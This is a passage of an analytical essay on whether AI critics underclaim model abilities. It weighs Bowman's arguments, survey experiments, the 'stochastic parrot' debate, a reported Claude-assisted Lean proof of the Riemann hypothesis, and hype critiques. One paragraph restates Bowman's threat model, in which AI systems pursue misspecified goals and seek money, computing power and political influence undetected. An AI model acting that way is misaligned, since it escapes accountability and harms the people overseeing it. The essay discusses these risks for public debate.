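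A rival explanation is that operators may disregard critics because people think less of experts who tell them not to act. In an experiment reported in *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts*, people rated a financial adviser's authority at 3.07 on average when the adviser recommended against a loan, and between 3.85 and 4.03 when the adviser recommended a small loan, a large loan or a delay. If AI critics lose some trust because their advice is unwelcome, greater accuracy would not win that trust back. The adviser who recommended a delay avoided the low rating, so critics might do better to ask for a delay while someone tests for bias than to tell a company to abandon its system.

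Overall, the evidence supports the middle step of Bowman's argument, that people trust a speaker less after a confident mistake, even on other subjects. But none of these studies involved companies that run AI systems or measured whether such a company would act on a warning it trusted.

### The preparation argument

Bowman's other argument is about the future:

1. Language systems will become much more capable, with large effects for good and ill.
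2. Safety research, regulation and outside support take time, so they have to begin before those systems arrive.
3. People decide how much to prepare partly from what researchers say that present systems can do.
4. If researchers understate this, people will prepare too little or too late.

Bowman based the first step on the falling price of computing, which would let developers train larger models even if they ran out of new ideas. He expected upheaval in education, medicine, law and other services over "many years or decades", along with more effective mass surveillance and misinformation. Models have since improved at least as fast as he expected.

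Bowman was also concerned about catastrophes that he thought most NLP researchers had never seen discussed. The companies or governments that first build highly capable AI could become so rich and so independent of human workers that nobody could hold them to account. A system could pursue a badly specified goal, or learn a slightly wrong version of a good one, and do great damage in an unfamiliar situation. Systems might seek money, computing power or political influence as a means to almost any goal. People cannot directly read the workings of neural networks, so they might not notice the danger, and the systems' usefulness would tempt them to deploy the systems anyway. Bowman wrote that none of these arguments was conclusive, but that he knew of no simple refutation.

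Even a reader who finds these risks far-fetched has a reason to want accurate reports. One foundation had already put more than $200 million into research on them. If the fears rested on a misunderstanding, Bowman argued, correcting it could free that money for better uses and make public or regulatory pressure less likely to hold back a useful technology. But researchers will have trouble getting worried people to believe their reassurances if they have a record of denying things that models could plainly do.

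### When an understated risk changes a decision

Whether an understatement does any harm depends on what people would have done with the correct figure. In an invented example, a dangerous capability may arrive within five years, and a government must decide now whether to prepare. Preparing means a loss of 1 unit and prevents all of the harm, while being caught unprepared means a loss of 20. If the chance of arrival is p, waiting has an expected loss of 20p, so preparing is better when 20p > 1, or when p is above 5%.

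| True chance | Chance the government hears | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the best decision | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | Prepare | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 2% | Wait | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 8% | 2% | Wait | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 1% | Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | Prepare | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the top row, cutting the true figure from 30% to 10% makes no difference, because 10% is still well above the 5% threshold. Understatement does harm only when it moves the figure from above 5% to below it, and the harm is greatest when the true chance is high. In the last row, hype causes a loss by moving the figure from below 5% to above it.

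In this example, hype can cause a loss of at most 1, from unnecessary preparation, while understatement can cause a loss of up to 19. That difference comes entirely from the invented numbers. If preparing meant a loss of 15, because it required giving up a very useful technology, the threshold would be 75%, and the largest possible loss would be 15 from hype and 5 from understatement. So the example cannot show that understatement is the worse error in general, and anyone who thinks it is must also argue that preparing involves little loss.

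Preparation may also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data. In the example, if preparing prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. Understating a 15% chance as 8% would then change the decision, although it would not have done so at the 5% threshold.

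Mild understatement matters less when the stakes are higher. If the loss from being caught unprepared is 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and a government that hears 1% instead of 10% will still prepare. Bowman makes much the same point when he writes that even a small risk of a global catastrophe "warrants a dramatic response". But then, for the catastrophes that worried him most, the decision would change only in response to statements that put the chance at practically nothing, such as Andrew Ng's comparison, which Bowman quotes, to worrying about "overpopulation on mars".

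Most real choices are matters of degree. A ministry that sets its safety budget in proportion to the risk will spend too little after even a mild understatement. Research papers also don't usually give probabilities, so an official who reads that models cannot handle negation has to guess what this implies about the next five years. An official who knows how quickly models improve may correct for it.

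### Whether warnings lead people to support preparation

The preparation argument also assumes that people who hear that AI is advancing quickly will want to do more about it. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this on 2,440 American adults. One group read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060. A control group read no forecast. Nearer dates did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. On average, reading a forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

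According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers, Menon and Zhang, suggested that people may have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. If disbelief explains the result, it fits Bowman's view that credibility comes first, but it also suggests that people who announce that everything is about to change may not be believed.

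A larger experiment did change opinion. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

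All of these statements treated AI as a powerful technology, so the experiment did not test what happens when critics belittle it. It does show that believing AI is powerful can make people want *less* government action if they expect its effects to be good. Battiston and colleagues also found that about 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% did. Just 24% of the control group knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, so most of the public did not know the technical point behind the parrot slogan.

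Seeing what AI can do may have more effect than reading forecasts. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The experiment is probably the closest test of Bowman's assumption, since the workers saw what the model could do and weren't told about dates or consequences.

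Longer exposure may also help. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and an initial median of 50% is not typical of the public.

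Bowman also had officials, funders and researchers in mind, and they may respond differently from the public. Finding out whether a dismissive claim led any government to prepare less would require studying the history of particular decisions. Still, these results weaken the simple version of his argument, that people who learn what AI can do will then support measures to deal with it.

### Rosenberg, Mounk and Bregman

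The journalist Casey Newton criticised comforting scepticism about AI in late 2024. Over the next two years, several essayists presented a version of the preparation argument to general readers and called the error "denial".

In a guest post for VentureBeat in late 2025, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argued that people call AI output "slop" and the industry a bubble because they fear losing their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet and are in denial, the first stage of grief. He concluded that denial "will only make us less prepared for the risks". Bowman reached the same conclusion. Rosenberg's psychological explanation is new but adds little, because he gives no evidence that fear explains the doubts, and frightened people can still be right about a bubble.

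He is more useful on what people should prepare for. He expects AI assistants to read faces, voices and even breathing, model how each user reacts, and use that model to influence them. In a longer version for Big Think, he also gives evidence that people have underestimated AI. In late 2019 and early 2020, a survey asked computer scientists when AI would be able to write short, readable Python programs for simple algorithms, and they gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2033. By 2025, models were solving far harder problems at the world finals for university programming teams. This is only one question from one survey, but it shows how a low estimate could have left planners with a decade less to prepare than they expected.

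In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk divides the dismissals into three kinds: that AI is incompetent, that it is just a stochastic parrot, and that it won't affect the economy much. He accepts the parrot argument's premise that chatbots predict the next word, but argues that if they do in moments what took skilled people weeks, they will change the world however they do it. Bowman had made nearly the same point about translation programs. Mounk also argues that human understanding may itself depend on matching patterns, but that claim is much more speculative, and his conclusion doesn't need it.

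Mounk's reply about the economy adds to his case. Weak economic effects are poor evidence of weak ability, because large gains in productivity require firms to reorganise, and in medicine strict regulation and the interests of doctors slow change further. But the same delay gives society more time to prepare, which makes early denial less harmful than Mounk suggests. He can also overstate his case, as when he writes, without citing any comparisons, that AI rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields.

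In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Rutger Bregman tells his own political side, the left, that it now treats AI as the right once treated climate change, retreating from one objection to the next as the evidence comes in. The comparison is effective, but he pieces the retreat together from statements by many different people and doesn't show that any one of them dropped one objection for another. He also attributes to Noam Chomsky, Bender and Gebru a "central conviction" that the project would soon stall, but most of the stochastic parrots paper was about costs and harms, some of which Bregman agrees have occurred.

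Bregman's best example of underclaiming is a widely shared report that 95% of corporate AI pilots produced no measurable return. By his account, the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never tried a pilot, so a quarter of the companies that had tried one succeeded. The error resembles the ones Bowman found in research papers, but it reached far more people.

Bregman can carelessly overstate AI's progress. He writes that AI's abilities are doubling every three months, based on measurements of time horizon by the research group METR, which he gives as 30 seconds in 2022 and six hours in 2025. That is a 720-fold increase in three years, or one doubling about every 3.8 months. Doubling every three months would have produced a 4,096-fold increase. The growth is remarkable either way, but a sceptical reader who checks the arithmetic has a reason to doubt the rest of the essay.

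Bregman gives a new reason why preparation might come too late. He argues that rulers historically granted rights because they needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service. If machines do much of the work, their owners will need other people less, and citizens will lose the leverage to demand a share of the wealth. Bowman also worried about unaccountable organisations, but Bregman explains how waiting could itself weaken people's ability to act. His argument depends on AI replacing a large part of human labour, which he acknowledges is very uncertain.

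Bregman's remedies are more expertise inside governments, international treaties and much more computing power in democratic countries. The need for more computing power does not follow from an accurate view of what AI can do. Someone could accept all of his evidence about progress and still want a moratorium. Bregman rejects a moratorium because developers would build their data centres elsewhere, which is a separate argument from his evidence about progress.

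## The reply that "stochastic parrot" describes a mechanism, not a level of ability

Mounk and Bregman both treat "stochastic parrot" as a low estimate of what AI can do. Bender says this misreads the phrase. She had followed its use on social media since the stochastic parrots paper came out, and in May 2026, a little over five years later, she answered her critics in the essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*.

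Bender mainly argues that the phrase describes how a language model produces text. It is not a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, so it does not predict which tasks a model will fail. She also objects to the paraphrase "just a parrot", because "just" implies that parrots rank low on a scale that leads up to human intelligence and beyond. She rejects that idea of progress altogether.

Bender answers two common objections. The first is that models write sentences and programs that appear nowhere in their training data. The word "stochastic" already allows for this, since a system that picks each word partly by chance will often produce a new sequence. The second is that developers now train many models on images as well as text. Bender grants such models at most a thin kind of understanding, which fits the octopus paper's concession that pictures could give a learner partial grounding.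 A model that matches the word "coconut" to photographs has linked an expression to something outside language, although it has never handled a coconut.

### What follows if no ability can refute the phrase

If Bender is right, no achievement by a language model can refute the phrase. But then nobody can use the phrase to forecast what models will fail to do, either. This follows from Bayes' rule. Let D be the statement that a system is a stochastic parrot, and let A be some ability, such as proving a hard theorem. Then

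P(D | A) / P(D) = P(A | D) / P(A)

The left side is how much discovering the ability should change someone's belief in the description. The right side is how much the description should change their expectation of the ability. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a system is a parrot, and thinks a parrot would be half as likely to prove the theorem as they consider the system to be overall. If the system then proves it, they should be only 30% sure that it is a parrot. If they stay at 60%, the description should never have lowered their expectations.

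Bender could answer that D is certain because engineers know how they build these systems. In that case, a system's proof of a theorem would be no reason to doubt D, but it would still refute the inference from "this is a parrot" to "this cannot prove theorems".

An accurate account of a mechanism may set no useful limit on performance. For example, a Markov chain is a system whose next step depends only on its current state and on chance. A language model with a fixed maximum input length fits this definition if its state is all the text in its current input. In older models the state was a few words, and engineers could count what usually followed them. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which makes more than 10^4,800 possible states. No collection of text could supply counts for more than a tiny fraction of these, so the network has to generalise, and we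 can infer almost nothing about how well it does so from the fact that it is a Markov chain.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven claims that people make with the phrase, including the claim that language models are Markov chains. The post calls that claim dead, but by "Markov chains" it means the older models based on word counts.

| What "stochastic parrot" can mean | Could new abilities count against it? | The post's verdict |
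|---|---|---|
| The model only reproduces counts of which words follow which | Yes | Dead |
| Its skill is brittle and will fail on unfamiliar problems | Yes | Ill or dead |
| It lacks the internal process that real reasoning requires | Only if the process affects performance | Ill or dead |
| It cannot update its beliefs after training | Yes | Dead |
| It has no goals of its own | Partly | Ill |
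| It cannot take responsibility for what it writes | No | Impossible to kill |
| It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | No | Impossible to kill |

The post's author complains that critics who lose the argument about one of these claims can move to another without admitting it. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake if they treat a new benchmark score as an answer to the objection that nobody is responsible for what a model writes.

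The 2021 paper is also harder to defend as pure description than Bender's reply suggests. Researchers can test its claims that language models stitch text together haphazardly and lack any model of the world. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, concludes that the paper's core claim is "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail". That is too strong, because even if the description implies nothing about ability, it can remind people that there may be nobody behind the words, which matters when a chatbot apologises or makes a promise.

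The phrase "stochastic parrot" cannot help a government decide whether to prepare for future AI. In a 2024 lecture, Bender asked whether any other field of science or technology judges the present by an imagined future. This is a fair objection to companies that excuse a product's faults by promising a better one. But governments routinely plan for floods and epidemics that have not happened yet. They need forecasts to do that, and by Bender's own account the phrase does not supply one.

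### What other people take the phrase to mean

Bender and Koller distinguished between the intent behind an expression and its conventional meaning. Bender's essay explains her intent in using "stochastic parrot", but her critics mostly object to the phrase's conventional meaning. The usual way to find that meaning would be to look at how people use the phrase.

Many people evidently use "stochastic parrot" as a low estimate of ability. Bender lists in *Media* a 2023 *La Repubblica* interview whose headline quotes her as calling ChatGPT "soltanto un pappagallo" (only a parrot). A 2025 headline from the Swiss broadcaster RTS quoted her as saying that AI is a stochastic parrot with no capacity for reasoning. Editors usually write headlines, and translation may have changed her words. However, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, as describing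 language models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", which is hard to distinguish from "just a parrot".

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper calls this sort of statement "highbrow misinformation". She borrows the term from Joseph Heath, who used it for claims about climate change that are seldom strictly false but still mislead. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, which only continues text, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued, "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Today's chatbots, which have had further training, answer the question and can write unlikely text on request. Piper concludes that it is false to say they merely guess the next word.

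One of her readers objected that every language model is still a next-token predictor and that the extra training only shifts its predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since the network still assigns a probability to every token. But after that training, the probabilities no longer estimate what someone on the internet would have written next, so "predictor" has lost much of its ordinary meaning.

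Piper's complaint about how journalists use the mechanism does not depend on who is right about this. She was criticizing an article in *The Atlantic* by Tyler Austin Harper, who kept promoting it as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. Arguing this way implies that the models are weak, which is underclaiming even if every sentence about the mechanism is true.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has defended the phrase as a warning about a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent system must be intelligent. Mitchell (2026) writes in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* that this is the error "the framing was designed to name". She is right that fluency alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A person can also accept the warning and still think models are highly capable. According to *Hunting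 Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell has separately argued that autonomous agents are unsafe to build, and recognises that they can do far more than parrot. Her position is some of the best evidence that a person can sincerely hold Bender's view of the phrase.

### "Just by chance"

Bender does seem to predict performance in other statements. Bender (2024) said in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she added that "you might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives stock answers at random.

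Taken literally, this is a false claim about accuracy. Someone who guesses at random will get all twenty of twenty yes-or-no questions right about once in a million attempts. A system that passes professional exams in law and medicine does far better than chance.

Bender may instead have meant that when developers train a model to produce plausible text, nothing in the training aims at truth, so a true answer is a lucky by-product even if the model gives one 95% of the time. Her slides support this interpretation, because they discuss a hypothetical chatbot with that accuracy. The remark would then be another description of the mechanism, but an incomplete one. Developers also reward models for answers that a program has checked, so in mathematics and programming, at least, training now aims at correct answers. The slides mention high scores from human raters but leave this out.

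She also dismissed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. She said people think this will make the output better, but papier-mâché made from good data is still papier-mâché. Researchers can test whether retrieval improves the output by counting errors with and without the documents.

She next grants that a chatbot can be highly accurate. According to the slides, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right half the time. This makes sense if people stop checking. Someone who checks every answer from the less accurate chatbot will accept none of its errors, while someone who trusts the more accurate one will accept five wrong answers in every hundred.

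Finally, Bender argued that even a perfectly accurate chatbot would be a bad way to find information. Someone who searches for how to treat club foot finds several kinds of source, learns how they differ and may realise that the question needs changing. A chatbot that supplies "the answer" ends this process early. The argument doesn't apply to every question, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes loses nothing by getting only the answer. But better models can't make it obsolete, because it is about what people should want from a search.

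### The debate with Sébastien Bubeck

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author on the influential 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They debated whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that human understanding draws on context and on cues from the speaker, while models have only the form of the words. She said that anyone who credits models with understanding is making an extraordinary claim, and that nobody can verify it while the relevant data is hidden. She argued that output that looks like reasoning is only a test of how closely a system models its training data.

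Bubeck thought that people could judge a system's understanding only by probing it in conversation, and he did not claim that test scores prove understanding. He suggested that people ask instead whether the system had helped *them* understand more. He also said that language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept these until they fully understood what the model had found.

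The two disagreed more about what to do than about what models had achieved. Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts, where she considers it worse than nothing. That is partly a claim about performance, because whether a chatbot is worse than nothing for a patient with no doctor depends on how good its advice is. Her remark about training data also comes close to a prediction. If models only imitate existing text, they should struggle with a problem nobody has solved.

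### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the number this predicts by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the prediction is about 78,627 and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000.

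Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

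This result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "just by chance". Lean deserves some of the credit because it lets an author discard every invalid step, but it does not show which of the endless valid steps lead towards the theorem. Alpöge also deserves some credit. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he had Claude and himself combine two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". He singles out Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of constructions, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. Choosing that length was a strategic decision that a proof checker could not have made.

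Claude also could not have copied an existing proof, since mathematicians had not accepted one. Mathematicians combine ideas from older work too, so modelling its training data in that sense would not distinguish Claude from them. The mistake that Mitchell describes does not apply either, because nobody's assessment of the 17 million lines of Lean depended on finding them charming.

Even so, the proof does not refute Bender's description of the mechanism. A formal proof is valid because of its form alone, and Lean's checkers manipulate symbols without any concept of a prime number. The octopus argument therefore never gave a reason to expect models to fail at this task. If a parrot can do this, calling a model a parrot gives a funding body or a ministry very little idea of what to expect from it. Success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks, however. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic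 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Whether the objectors deny an ability or value something else

Aaronson's title was ironic, and so many people on social media accused him of belittling the models that he added a note saying so. The irony works only if readers assume that a stochastic parrot could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. If people generally understood the phrase as Bender does, the title would have been an ordinary news report. Aaronson doesn't doubt the models' ability, but he does not think 17 million lines of code will satisfy mathematicians, who will want to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He expects that to take years.

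The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is much angrier. It accuses AI companies of putting technical validity above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding", and says that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof. In one sentence, the association also questions the result itself, writing on the day of the announcement that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty" that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" a day later. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since absolute certainty is too much to ask of any long proof, but anyone who took the association to be predicting an error soon saw that prediction fail.

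The rest of the statement assumes that AI is powerful. The association calls programs that investigate deep mathematics "instruments of power", fears that their uncontrolled growth threatens society, and demands democratic oversight of the companies. Someone who thought the models were incompetent would have no reason to write this. The statement is also close to the political response that Bowman feared underclaiming would delay.

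In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof", though they grant that "AI is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures". They argue that a proof traditionally gave people their own reasons to believe a theorem, so in principle nobody had to take someone else's word for it. For this to work, people must be able to understand the proof and share it. Published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why they are still convincing is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs, which many people therefore regard as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal and insist that proofs be intelligible.

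Events that week showed that a proof can be certain without being intelligible. Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a rival proof of about 900 pages without AI. According to Williams, mathematicians were still working through it on 24 November. They had taken about a day to certify the 17 million lines that nobody could read.

De Toffoli and Duede are therefore making a claim about what mathematicians should value. Like Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, it risks being misread. Someone who sees only the headline, with "proof" in quotation marks, may conclude that AI did not settle the question.

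Explaining a proof is also an ability, and the record on it was poor at first. Alpöge decided that any written version would be unreadable. He gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. By 22 November, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, which rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. On 25 November, a new version of the Lean proof appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein confirmed that version too. A short formal proof is not necessarily readable, but the complaint that nobody understands the argument could become outdated as quickly as any other statement about what AI has not done.

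Some writers had plainly denied an ability. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay of August 2026, acknowledged "stunning mathematical results" but asserted that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The November proof is strong evidence against this, at least for proving theorems. The same month, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof did not make that sentence wrong, because it described the state of the problem at the time and implied nothing about what a model might do later.

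### A critic who gave up the metaphor for agents

Even if Bender's account of the phrase is right, critics still have to decide whether to use it. In *On Flocks*, a critic of AI describes defending it in San Francisco to a room of people who design agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The critic realised that people who hear "stochastic parrots" "often just stop listening". The critic had earlier extended the metaphor by calling agents "stochastic flocks", because several copies of a model now work together and regulate one another. After that meeting, and after reading Mitchell's essay, the critic stopped applying the parrot metaphor to agents but still accepted it as a description of how language models produce text.

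Bender objected that the hostility to this particular metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny", and the critic agreed that people had directed a striking amount of anger at a paper by a group of women. If prejudice is the main reason people stop listening, a new metaphor from the same authors might fare no better. Bender also asked what the critic thought models could do that the paper's authors denied. The critic answered that models produce text, code and images that are sometimes what people asked for, often with hidden downsides.

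This critic's serious objections to AI concern hidden labour, environmental damage and the loss of anyone to hold responsible, and they never depended on AI being useless. If someone has a real use for a coding agent and is willing to hear about those problems, the critic sees no reason to begin by insisting that the agent does not work, and calls doing so "extremely counter-productive". Bowman's example of people who stop listening for this reason was operators of language models. One critic's experience is weak evidence of how common the reaction is, but this critic had gone to San Francisco to defend the "stochastic parrots" critique.

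## The reply that hype does the greater harm

The critic who stopped applying the parrot metaphor to agents wanted to warn people about hidden labour and environmental damage without first insisting that the agents do not work. Many hype critics, who hold that exaggerated claims about AI are a main source of its harms, would say this concedes too much. In their view, people often get hurt because an institution wrongly believed that a system worked. Understatement might leave a government less ready for future systems, but exaggeration has already led police to arrest innocent people.

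### Skipping the question of whether a system works

In 2022, Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to ask whether people are using an AI system ethically without first asking whether it works or provides any benefit. They called this mistake the fallacy of AI functionality. They collected cases of failure, sorted them by type, and pointed out that policymakers have more remedies available once they ask whether a system works.

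It matters in practice whether a regulator first asks if a program works or if it is fair. Suppose a company finds that its program for sorting job applications accepts men more often than women, and adjusts it until the rates match. If the program was no better than a coin toss at finding good employees, the adjustment doesn't change that, and the company still treats both men and women badly. A regulator who first asked for evidence that the program works would have a simpler case, because the product does not do what the seller promised.

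This is also a problem for Bowman's argument about credibility, which begins with an operator who sees that a system works. An employer who uses such a program sees how the people it accepted perform, but never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The employer's confidence may therefore rest on very little evidence, and a critic who says the system doesn't work may be right even though the employer disagrees.

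Unlike Bowman's operator, who could observe some results, police who rely on a faulty facial recognition match may notice no error until the suspect objects. *The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to a frame from a video of someone else committing a theft. The detectives did not acknowledge the mistake until Williams held the frame next to his face.

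Even a very accurate system could fail in this way. Suppose a system wrongly matches an innocent person's photo only once in a million comparisons. A search of 49 million photos will produce about 49 false matches, so even if the system also finds the thief's photo, police who treat a match as an identification will be wrong about 98% of the time. The seller could still truthfully advertise an error rate of one in a million. An average error rate can also hide how poorly a system works for the people most at risk; Williams is Black, as are most of the people in known cases of false matches.

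### Bender and Hanna's case against hype

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team, define hype as inflating the importance of something that customers supposedly must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. This covers more than overclaiming, since a seller can make people afraid of missing out without saying anything false.

Their account of hype begins with the label "AI", which companies apply to programs that make decisions about bail or loans, classify faces, recommend films, translate speech, and generate text and images. These programs have little in common. But someone who has seen a chatbot answer questions on any topic may be more willing to let a quite different program decide who receives a welfare benefit, because both supposedly run on the same "intelligence". In her lecture to humanities scholars, Bender added that the usefulness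 of protein-folding models to biologists makes it harder to criticise chatbots sold under the same name.

This explains well how people come to trust a system too much. It also explains some underclaiming, because when different systems share a label, people can generalize from failures as easily as from successes. A reader who learns that "AI" invented court cases in 2023 may conclude that "AI" cannot find flaws in software in 2026. Bender and Hanna's remedy, to talk about automation and say exactly what someone is automating, would help with both mistakes.

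Bender's lecture is less convincing where she says AI is now everywhere because of enormous investment rather than technical advances. The two are hard to separate, since the investment pays for the computing power that has made models more capable.

The evidence in *The AI Con* is mostly individual cases. Bender and Hanna describe several and write that in each one "someone oversold an automated system", people relied on what they had heard, and somebody got hurt. The opening chapter also lists present-day harms that they think deserve more attention than science fiction. Some of these harms do not depend on overselling.

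| Case from *The AI Con* | What happened | Did the harm come from a system failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M University, 2023 | A professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed its answer and gave the whole class incomplete grades. | Yes |
| Lawsuit against an airline, 2023 | A lawyer cited precedents from ChatGPT that did not exist, and the court fined him. | Yes |
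| British A-levels, 2020 | An algorithm set students' grades partly from the results of earlier students at their schools. | Partly, but the rule was also unfair |
| "Undressing" apps | Students made fake sexual images of classmates. | No |
| The Gospel, Gaza, 2023 | The Israeli military used a system to expand its list of targets greatly. | Not necessarily |

The two ChatGPT cases fit the argument well. The professor had no reason to think that ChatGPT could recognise its own writing, and some final-year students temporarily lost their diplomas as a result. But the undressing apps hurt people because they work. Telling a school that image generators are unimpressive would not protect anyone, and might delay a rule against the apps.

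The same is true of some harms to workers. Bender and Hanna argue in *Beyond the Hype* that image and text generators cannot do the jobs of designers and journalists adequately, but "perform well enough for careers to be cut short". Employers then rehire people at a fraction of their old pay to correct the machine's output. Hanna told GeekWire in 2025 that AI probably won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. If she is right, an employer's exaggerated belief in a system can hurt workers even when the system falls short of it. But as the generators become cheaper and more capable, employers can decide to replace workers with a less exaggerated view of what the generators can do.

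It can be hard to decide which kind of harm has occurred. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, for example, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

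The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot say how much the software contributed. Both accounts could be true. A program that proposes targets faster than officers can check them may pass on an old mistake without malfunctioning. Bender and Hanna made a similar point about the Gospel, which they say was used to speed up and justify target selection. In such cases, it matters whether the whole arrangement works, including the data and the people who are supposed to check it.

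Hype also has far more money behind it than understatement. According to Bender and Hanna, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their investments for that quarter. A researcher who belittles a rival's model to make a new one look better has no comparable financial backing. This is a strong reason to expect overclaiming to be more common in public, although it does not show which claims are false.

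### Criti-hype and talk of catastrophe

Hype critics also accuse other critics of helping the companies. Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that adopts a company's exaggerated claims, and sometimes inflates them further, to warn about them. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with Cory Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly offers investors. A critic who warns that Meta's advertising can control people's minds is repeating Meta's sales pitch, and gives the company free publicity if the advertising doesn't work nearly that well.

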